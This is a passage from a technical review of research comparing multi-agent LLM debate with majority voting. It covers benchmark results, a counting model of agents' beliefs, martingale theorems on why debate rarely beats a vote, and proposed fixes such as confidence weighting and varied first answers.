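Choi and colleagues also gave the Qwen2.5-7B agents different personas, such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer for GSM8K, and doctor and psychologist for medicine. The vote still clearly beat the best debate on GSM8K, 93.7% to 89.0%. On medicine, the best debate beat the vote, 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. The personas may have helped there, but the researchers tried nine debate settings, and the highest of nine scores is likely to slightly overstate how well that setting works.

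### What keeping correct answers could be worth

Choi and colleagues next used the answer key during the debate. Once an agent gave the right answer, their program locked that answer for all later rounds. The average for five-round debate among Qwen2.5-7B agents rose from 70.84% to 82.89%. (The table above implies 70.50% for ordinary debate, because the paper gives two slightly different formal logic scores.) No working system would have the answer key, but the result is a rough upper limit on what protecting correct answers could achieve in these debates. It is 12 points higher than ordinary debate and 6 points higher than the vote.

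The upper bound is higher than a method that protected only correct first answers could reach, because the program also locks in lucky guesses. HH-RLHF has only two options, and Qwen agents did no better than chance on it. An agent that keeps switching at random will eventually land on the right option, and the program then keeps it there. Locking raised accuracy on this test from 50.7% to 59.7%, and some of that gain probably came from guesses.

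Debate can do worse than the vote even when agents keep their right answers. On arithmetic, five-round debate with locking scored 94.0%, compared with 99.0% for the vote. This can happen, for example, when two agents start with the right answer and the other three each start with a different wrong one. The right answer wins the vote on the first answers, but it loses after debate if the other three agents settle on the same wrong answer.

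Two other rules needed no answer key. Under the first, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. Under the second, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer and otherwise replied as usual. These rules raised the five-round average from 70.84% to 75.24% and 75.77%.

Following the majority helped on these tests because the first majority was usually right, even though wrong majorities often draw in correct agents. Keeping the majority's members from changing their answers therefore preserved more right answers than wrong ones. At least nine-tenths of the improvement came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where the first vote had been right 99% and 94% of the time.

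Both rules improve the average accuracy of debate but make correct minorities less likely to prevail. The first rule prevents them from winning over members of a wrong majority, and the second pushes them to join it. This hardly affects average accuracy when wrong majorities are rare, but it gives up the cases in which discussion could correct the majority. If every agent always followed the majority, the debate would reproduce the vote on the first answers. Neither rule's average exceeded the vote's 76.91%, so the rules recovered some of the accuracy lost through debate but gave no reason to prefer debate to the vote.

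Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged.

### Earlier doubts

Other researchers had questioned the gains from debate within months of the first papers. In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit and colleagues tested debate mainly on medical questions and found that it did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's recount of 28 of their comparisons, debate on average matched a single answer and scored 2.1 points below a baseline that combined several answers. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a single agent with a detailed prompt could nearly match the best discussion method, though they tailored the prompt to the task and used only three datasets.

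Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), comparing five debate methods with single agents on nine benchmarks. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Llama 3.1 models. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the early papers. But no debate method significantly beat one agent told to think step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

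On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when answering directly, 74.7% with Du and colleagues' form of debate, 80.7% with step-by-step reasoning, and 82.1% with a vote among several step-by-step answers. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, because the debate prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and adding that request improved debate's results. Even so, a single agent with a better prompt could achieve part of the improvement that earlier studies had credited to discussion.

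Zhang and colleagues were more hopeful about mixing models. They ran Du and colleagues' debate procedure with each reply drawn at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Average accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 74.3% when every reply came from GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when every reply came from Llama. However, they did not compare the mixed debate with a vote across both models, which would also benefit from the models' different strengths.

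Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, allowed debate and the vote the same number of replies, up to 16 each. On MATH-500, the vote was best for every open Qwen2.5 model they tested. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, debate did relatively better with small models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 11.1% with its best debate layout and 8.9% with a vote, but the vote scored higher with Qwen2.5-14B (20.6% against 20.0%) and GPT-4o (16.7% against 13.3%). The combined AIME test had only 60 problems, so debate's lead with the 3B model is little more than one problem.

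Their most encouraging result for correct minorities came from debates among four agents in which only one began with the right answer. The group still ended up right 64% of the time. A vote on the first answers would usually get such cases wrong, or at best tie. However, errors in open-ended mathematics vary, so the lone agent may often have faced three different wrong answers instead of a united majority, which would make the others much easier to win over. Yang and colleagues suggest that discussion helps on very hard problems because the agents can check a rare correct solution that a vote would overlook.

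### Newer models at equal cost

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 open-weight models, including several from the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In each debate, three copies of a model wrote nine replies in total, and the baseline was a vote among nine independent answers. Each model answered 100 questions from each of the first four tests below.

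| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |

Only the difference on CommonsenseQA is statistically significant, and it favours the vote. Debate was therefore about as accurate as voting, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long. It did not reduce accuracy on arithmetic, so debate does not always cause the collapse that Choi and colleagues saw.

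Ferreira and colleagues nearly reached different conclusions because of technical limits. A model can process only so much text at once, and some reasoning models wrote so much during debates that they had no room left for a final answer. The scoring program counted these empty replies as wrong. In one setting, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on GPQA with a small limit and 82% with a larger one. Fixing this across the affected debates reduced debate's average deficit from 1.8 points to 0.1.

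The other error favoured debate. On GPQA, a cap on reasoning length cut off some models partway through their independent answers. In later rounds of debate, they could reach a conclusion sooner by building on their peers' replies. Debate appeared to beat the vote by 3.2 points under the original cap. After the researchers raised the cap, debate trailed by 0.6 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

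Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched debate and voting on tokens instead of the number of replies, using five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Debate scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 6.5-point advantage for the vote to a 3.5-point advantage for debate, so debate may still have a modest benefit. But when the researcher replaced the peers' messages with messages about other questions, accuracy was still 55.0%, so the content of the discussion seems to have contributed little.

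The tokens used for a debate can also go to one agent that reasons for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions that required combining several facts. In the debates, two agents answered and criticised each other, and a further model call produced the final answer.

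With only 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but that budget left almost no room for reasoning. With 500, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 39.0% to 38.0%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically level with the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception, scoring 66.0% with debate and 60.0% alone on one dataset at 500 tokens. However, a single Gemini agent tended to show far less reasoning than its budget allowed, so the two systems may not have done equal amounts of reasoning. Tran and Kiela did not test a plain vote, so their experiment shows that longer thinking is a strong alternative to debate, but not whether a vote would beat either one.

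Discussion can help only to a limited extent when all the agents receive the same question, because their messages are based on information that a single agent already has. Passing messages cannot add to this information and may lose some of it. Debate can still help agents use the information better, for instance by drawing attention to a mistake, but so can extra samples or longer reasoning.

### Where debate came out ahead

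Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion could improve on the first vote. They varied the number of debate rounds in ten teams, each made up of three different models. A vote on the first answers averaged 84.6% accuracy. One round of discussion raised this to 87.2%, and further rounds added almost nothing. Across their debates, changes from a wrong answer to a correct one were nearly twice as common as the reverse. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model.

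In a larger set of 80 mixed teams, a vote among nine answers from the same models did slightly better than debate, averaging 89.4% against 88.4%. Debate did better in a few groups of teams, including those made up entirely of strong models, where it led by 0.4 points. Its largest significant lead was 2.8 points on MMLU, in five-agent teams made up of four different models and a second copy of the weakest. With so many comparisons, some of these leads are probably due to chance.

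More elaborate forms of debate have produced better results. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence to debates among three agents. For each of the three models tested, it beat a vote among nine answers on average. An experiment would have to give the voting agents the same memory to show that the discussion caused the improvement. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses different models and moves to stages of debate that use more computation only when agents fail to agree. It scored 54.04% on GPQA, compared with 52.53% when a simple vote among independent agents decided instead. If this was the 198-question Diamond set, as the percentages suggest, the difference is three questions.

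*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average under the same cost ceiling, with many gains and losses cancelling out. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by Wunderlich and colleagues, makes a stronger case. Its multi-agent systems led by an average of 2.0 points in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's review, but that figure comes from only two configurations, compared at roughly similar cost and not question by question.

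In all eight other studies covered by the same review, the multi-agent systems did worse on average than baselines that combined several answers or had a matched budget. Of 123 configurations that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat a baseline that combined several. Six of the nine studies were designed to test claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, so these proportions do not represent the whole field. The comparisons also leave out the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which might make better use of their peers' arguments.

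Discussion has a clearer purpose in hidden-profile tasks, where agents hold separate clues that a vote cannot combine. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested five Llama agents on such tasks. Debate found the right option 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 independent answers using almost the same amount of compute. Both did worse than random guessing among the four options, which would have scored 25%, while a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The agents seldom disclosed all their private clues, so most groups stayed with the wrong option, which the evidence they held in common favoured.

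Another way to reduce the number of model calls is to debate only some questions. *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) tests a system that starts a debate when confidence in the first answer is low. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, it scored 71.18% with an average of 2.53 calls per question. Debating every question took six calls and scored 70.74%, the same as a single answer without debate.

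## A mathematical model of debate and the conditions it needs

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate rarely beat a vote. They explain this with a model in which agents only count their peers' answers. Under certain conditions, debate in this model leaves each agent, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it was at the start. Later papers mostly accept this result but change the assumptions, and each proposes something that could make debate favour the right answer.

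### Beliefs as counts

In the model, each agent has a positive number, or count, for every possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. An agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, written (2, 1), therefore gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. (Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer using those probabilities, but this gives the same shares on average.)

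In each debate round, the agent reads the previous round's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching count for each. If three of five answers were right, (2, 1) becomes (5, 3), and the agent's next answer has a 5/8 chance of being right. Larger counts make the agent's belief harder to change. Agents with counts of (2, 1) and (20, 10) are both right two-thirds of the time, but reading five wrong answers lowers the first agent's chance to 25% and the second's only to 57%.

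A similar process in mathematics is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn containing balls of two colours and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect, but the process favours neither colour.

### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns a vote on the first answers. Let Δ be the right answer's chance minus that of the most likely wrong answer, and let *K* be the number of possible answers. If Δ is positive and *N* identical agents answer independently, with *N* > *K*/Δ², then:

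P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp[−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²]

The right-hand side approaches 1 as the group grows. The right answer only needs to be more likely than each other answer, even if its chance is below 50%. For small groups the guarantee is weak or absent. With counts of (2, 1), Δ is 1/3 and *K* is 2, so the theorem covers only groups of more than 18 agents. For 100 agents it guarantees at least an 84% chance that the vote is right, although the true chance is above 99.9%. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, a larger group makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

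The second theorem concerns debate. It applies when an agent's chance of being right equals the average chance among the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. That chance is then a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. The proof is short:

*Let an agent's counts add up to A, and let p be its chance of being right, so that its count for the right answer is pA. It reads n answers. By the averaging condition, it expects np of them to be right. Its expected chance in the next round is therefore (pA + np)/(A + n) = p.*

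The condition holds for identical agents that all read one another, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own answers, so reconsidering alone is also neutral in the model.

### Five agents with two possible answers

Suppose five agents each start with counts of (2, 1) and read all five first answers. The table lists each possible outcome of round 0 and what follows from it.

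| Right first answers | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.2% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 75.0% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| 0 | 0.4% | 25.0% | 10.4% |

The first vote is right in the top three rows, which together have a probability of 79.0%. Weighted by the probability of each row, the third column averages 66.7%, the same two-thirds each agent started with, and the last column averages 75.7%. The vote has therefore become less accurate, although the agents' average accuracy is unchanged.

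The vote gets worse because the agents no longer make independent mistakes. They have all read the same five answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them all. The correlation between two agents' answers rises from zero to about 0.08, which makes five votes worth about 3.8 independent ones by the formula for effective votes that Kohli used. A second round of debate lowers the vote's accuracy further, to 74.8%.

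Agents in this example change their answers often. A correct agent switches to a wrong answer 29.2% of the time, and a wrong agent switches to the correct answer 58.3% of the time. The corrective rate is twice the harmful rate, which keeps average accuracy unchanged when agents start two-thirds correct. The theorem therefore allows many flips in both directions, as long as they balance on average.

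Because of this balance, the model can produce a modest fall in the vote's accuracy but not in the agents' average accuracy. The agents can have a net loss of right answers, as happened in several of Wynn and colleagues' groups, only if the averaging condition fails or they respond to what they read differently than in the model.

### When agents differ

If agents have different chances of being right, the theorem no longer applies to each one separately. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent reads all the others and each agent's counts add up to the same total. In a group of one strong agent with counts of (9, 1) and two weak ones with counts of (5, 5), one round lowers the strong agent's expected chance of being right from 90% to 83.8% and raises each weak agent's from 50% to 53.1%. The average stays at 63.3%, so weak agents can make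 a strong one less accurate without lowering the group's average.

A peer that never changes its answer has a worse effect. Suppose four agents start with (2, 1) and the fifth gives the wrong answer in every round. Each round then adds at least one wrong answer to the other agents' counts. The four agents' expected chance of being right falls from 66.7% to 58.3% after one round and 53.8% after two, and drops below half in the fourth. The decline slows because each new answer is a smaller share of the total. The theorem doesn't cover agents that never update, so the model can account for some of the harm done by a persistent peer.

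The layout of the debate can also break the condition. When three identical agents sit in a line and read only their neighbours, their beliefs can differ after one round, and the middle agent's belief need not equal the average of all three. Choi and colleagues give a similar counterexample for four agents in a ring.

### How well the model fits

As evidence for the theorem, Choi and colleagues plotted the agents' average accuracy over five debate rounds and described the lines as essentially flat. Several were, including two for Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed between 80.2% and 80.3% on medicine and between 78.7% and 79.0% on HellaSwag. But on formal logic, Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% after the first round to 40.5% after the fifth. The plots also begin after the first round, so they leave out the largest changes, such as Qwen's collapse on arithmetic and its fall of almost 10 points on GSM8K.

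They also tested the theorem more directly by running the next round five times from the same set of answers. On formal logic, Qwen agents that were 36.3% accurate averaged 38.6% in the next round, and agents at 40.0% averaged 41.0%. In the other four comparisons, three of them with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy changed by about one point or less. This is better evidence, but the agents read only some of their peers' answers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a martingale in that setup.

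Average accuracy can also stay flat when agents behave quite differently from the model. If debate raised agents' chance of being right from 70% to 90% on half the questions and lowered it from 30% to 10% on the other half, average accuracy would stay at 50%. Agents that follow the majority would produce this pattern, because they would become more accurate on questions where most were initially right and less accurate where most were initially wrong.

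Real agents seem to follow majorities more strongly than the model allows. In the model, an agent that reads three answers for one option and two for the other chooses the majority option with a probability of at most about 60%, unless it already leaned that way. Even if the agents had almost no belief of their own, the chance of all five agreeing in the next round would be only 9%. In actual debates, groups often become unanimous within a round or two.

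The model also leaves out reasoning. A correct derivation and an answer letter with no explanation each add 1 to a count, and an agent can't find its own mistake by thinking again. But in Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o became more accurate when it reconsidered alone. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique" to the model for this reason. Under the same averaging condition, the peers' influence cancels out and only the critique can change an agent's expected belief. If training makes the critique favour right answers, the agents' expected belief in the right answer rises during debate.

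### Giving more weight to confident answers

In the basic model, a hesitant answer counts as much as a certain one. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each agent attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer, and peers add that number to their counts instead of 1. Their theorem states that if agents are identical, read all the other agents' answers, and are more confident on average when right, then the expected belief in the right answer never falls and sometimes rises, which makes that belief a *submartingale*.

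Suppose the five agents with counts of (2, 1) always express a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.6 when wrong. After one round, their expected chance of being right rises from 66.7% to 71.0%, and a vote is right 82% of the time, up from 79%. But weighting their first answers by confidence, without any discussion, would make the vote right 87% of the time. The right answer would win with three or more supporters and tie with two, assuming a coin toss settles ties.

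The theorem needs more than a higher average confidence for right answers, because its proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Suppose wrong answers always have a confidence of 0.5, while right ones have 1.0 in 51% of cases and 0.01 in the rest. Right answers have the higher average, but the expected belief in them falls slightly. The result holds if, for every level of confidence, right answers are more likely than wrong ones to exceed it.

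The assumption also requires confidence to be informative, which it often isn't in models that haven't been trained to report it accurately. When Zhu and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Training with rewards for accurate confidence raised both scores to about 0.76. The researchers then trained the agents to use their peers' confidence during debate.

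Their second proposal is to start from more varied answers. The program samples ten first answers instead of five and keeps five that include as many distinct answers as possible. The share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 did not produce more distinct answers.

The theorem behind this proposal assumes that debates succeed at least as often when they start with more distinct answers, which is plausible for hard questions. If two of the ten samples are right and the other eight share one wrong answer, picking five at random misses the right answer 22% of the time, while the program always keeps it. But if eight are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the program keeps both wrong answers, and the share of right answers falls from 80% of the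 ten samples to 60% of the five selected.

Zhu and colleagues tested both proposals with five agents and five rounds. These are average accuracies over GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
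| Both | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied answers, trained without a reward for confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |

Varied first answers removed most of the harm from debate, but on MMLU both models still scored more than two points below the vote. The confidence reward added about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama (last two rows). There is no vote among the trained agents' own first answers for comparison, so some of the lead over the ordinary vote may come from training rather than discussion.

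Across 26,624 debates per model, variety in the first answers correlated very weakly with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama), though the correlation was statistically significant. During training, agents also learned to skip the discussion and write only a final answer, so the researchers had to add a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think" to make them engage with their peers.

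In one of their published debates, the right answer won for a reason that neither the number of agents supporting it nor their confidence captures. The question asks for the phase of the Moon if it sets at noon. Two agents chose the waning crescent, two the full moon and one the third quarter, which is correct. The agent that chose the third quarter rated its confidence at only 2 out of 10, and both full-moon agents rated theirs at 3. One of the full-moon agents still switched to the third quarter because it found the other agent's reasoning "particularly strong".

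### A proof that debate beats the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion to Choi and colleagues by starting from a different model. As in Estornell and Liu's theory, an agent infers an underlying concept from the question and from its peers' replies. Hu and colleagues make five main assumptions:

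- An agent is more likely to answer correctly under the true concept than under any other.
- Every agent finds the question more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- No agent rules out any concept completely.
- Replies are independent of one another, given the concept.
- At least one first reply, the "seed", fits the true concept better than it fits any other.

Their first theorem states that agents are more accurate, on average, after reading replies that include a seed than after reading replies that don't. It doesn't compare accuracy before and after debate, so a round can still make an agent less accurate even when the replies include a seed. In the earlier jacket calculation, one right reply among five left the agent at 53% instead of 22%, consistent with the theorem, but the agent had started at 90%.

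The second theorem states that the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers. This can't hold in every case that meets the assumptions, because debate can at best equal the vote when all the first answers are right. The second assumption also favours debate, because it means every agent treats the question itself as evidence for the truth. A shared misconception of the kind Estornell and Liu describe would violate that assumption.

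In the experiments, seven copies of a model judged answers or solved problems for up to ten rounds, stopping when all seven agreed. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost six and tied one, with an average lead of 0.3 points. Most differences were within the margins of error, which ranged from about 2 to 8 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained on all six tests, by 2.1 points on average. Its largest gain was from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, a test of judging which reply follows an instruction better. But Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks. The theorem's conclusion therefore fits Gemini better than the smaller models.

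Hu and colleagues also counted how many agents were right in each round. On JudgeBench, a test of judging difficult answers, the counts were spread out at first, but by round 2 the seven agents in most groups were either all right or all wrong. This would happen if agents followed majorities more strongly than they do in the counting model.

### Whether a right answer is available and recognised

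Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale as describing debate among agents that can't tell good answers from bad ones. In their tests, Qwen2.5-3B showed no upward drift and little gain over the vote. The newer Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of the vote from round to round under the same procedure.

They separate the supply of right answers from the group's ability to pick them out. *Recoverable headroom* is the share of questions on which at least one first answer is right but the vote is wrong. These are mostly questions with a correct minority. Let *V* be the share on which the first vote is right, *H* the recoverable headroom, and *M* the share on which no first answer is right. Let *L* be the share of right votes that debate loses, *R* the share of the headroom it recovers, and *I* the share of the remaining questions it gets right. Then:

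gain over the vote = *HR* + *MI* − *VL*

This is an identity, so it holds for any debate. In the worked example, the vote is right 79.0% of the time and there is headroom in 20.6% of cases. One round of debate between agents that only count answers recovers the correct minority answer in 45.5% of the headroom cases, which adds 9.4 points. It also loses the correct answer in 16.0% of the cases where the vote was right, which subtracts 12.7 points. The third term is close to zero, so accuracy ends up 3.3 points below the vote's.

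Zhao and colleagues represent agents that check answers by adding extra counts for evidence. These raise the belief in the right answer only if its share of the extra counts is larger than its share of the existing ones. When a minority holds the right answer, that answer overtakes the wrong one only if its lead in extra counts exceeds its deficit in existing counts. For example, suppose five agents each start with counts of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. If only one agent gives the right answer, everyone's counts become 3 and 5, so the right answer needs over 2 more units of evidence than the wrong one.

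A correct first answer is therefore not enough by itself. In the worked example, at least one agent starts with the correct answer in 99.6% of debates, yet the agents' expected accuracy doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues tested whether evidence has an effect of its own by keeping the proposed answers fixed and varying the evidence for them. Correct evidence changed both the model's answer probabilities and its decisions.

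They also found that debate improved more on the vote when there was more headroom at the start. To create headroom, they produced varied agents by making small random changes to one model's weights, then selected agents that tended to solve different questions.

Ordinary debate among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% on eight tests, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers that used the same total computation. Most of this lead comes from one 60-question test of moral judgement, on which debate scored 50.0% and the vote 30.0%. On the other seven tests, debate led by an average of 0.8 points. Selecting complementary agents raised the score on the moral test to 63.3%.

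### Starting a discussion only when an agent is unsure

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the theorems of Choi and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues apply to different situations. They say debate is neutral when agents are alike and influence one another equally, and helps when a right reply has more influence than a wrong one. They therefore replace open discussion with a leader that answers alone and, only if it is unsure, consults peers one at a time.

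The system measures the leader's uncertainty using the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, not the confidence it states. These probabilities helped predict whether an answer was right across 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. Answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least likely word fragment had a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 50%.

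Let *u* be the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, ρ the minimum chance that a peer it consults then offers a right seed, and δ the minimum improvement in accuracy when one does. Yoa and colleagues prove that:

accuracy with consultation ≥ the leader's accuracy alone + *u*ρδ

If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, finds a right seed in half of those cases and then improves by 20 points, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof also assumes that consulting peers without a right seed does no harm on average. This is a large assumption, because wrong peers are likely to sway an unsure leader that has the right answer.

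In the experiments, the leader system used few tokens and was usually slightly more accurate than the alternatives. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per question for a vote among seven answers, a two-round debate among three agents, and the leader system.

| Model and test | One agent | Vote | Debate | Leader system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
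| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4% (400) | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) | 93.4% (400) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

The leader system's lead over the better of voting and debate was at most 2.2 points in these four rows, but it used less than a quarter of the vote's tokens. Running it five times on MATH-500 and taking a vote raised Gemini's accuracy to 88.0%, with about as many tokens as the ordinary vote. Yoa and colleagues did not test a leader that reconsiders alone when unsure, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering doubtful answers rather than from the peers.
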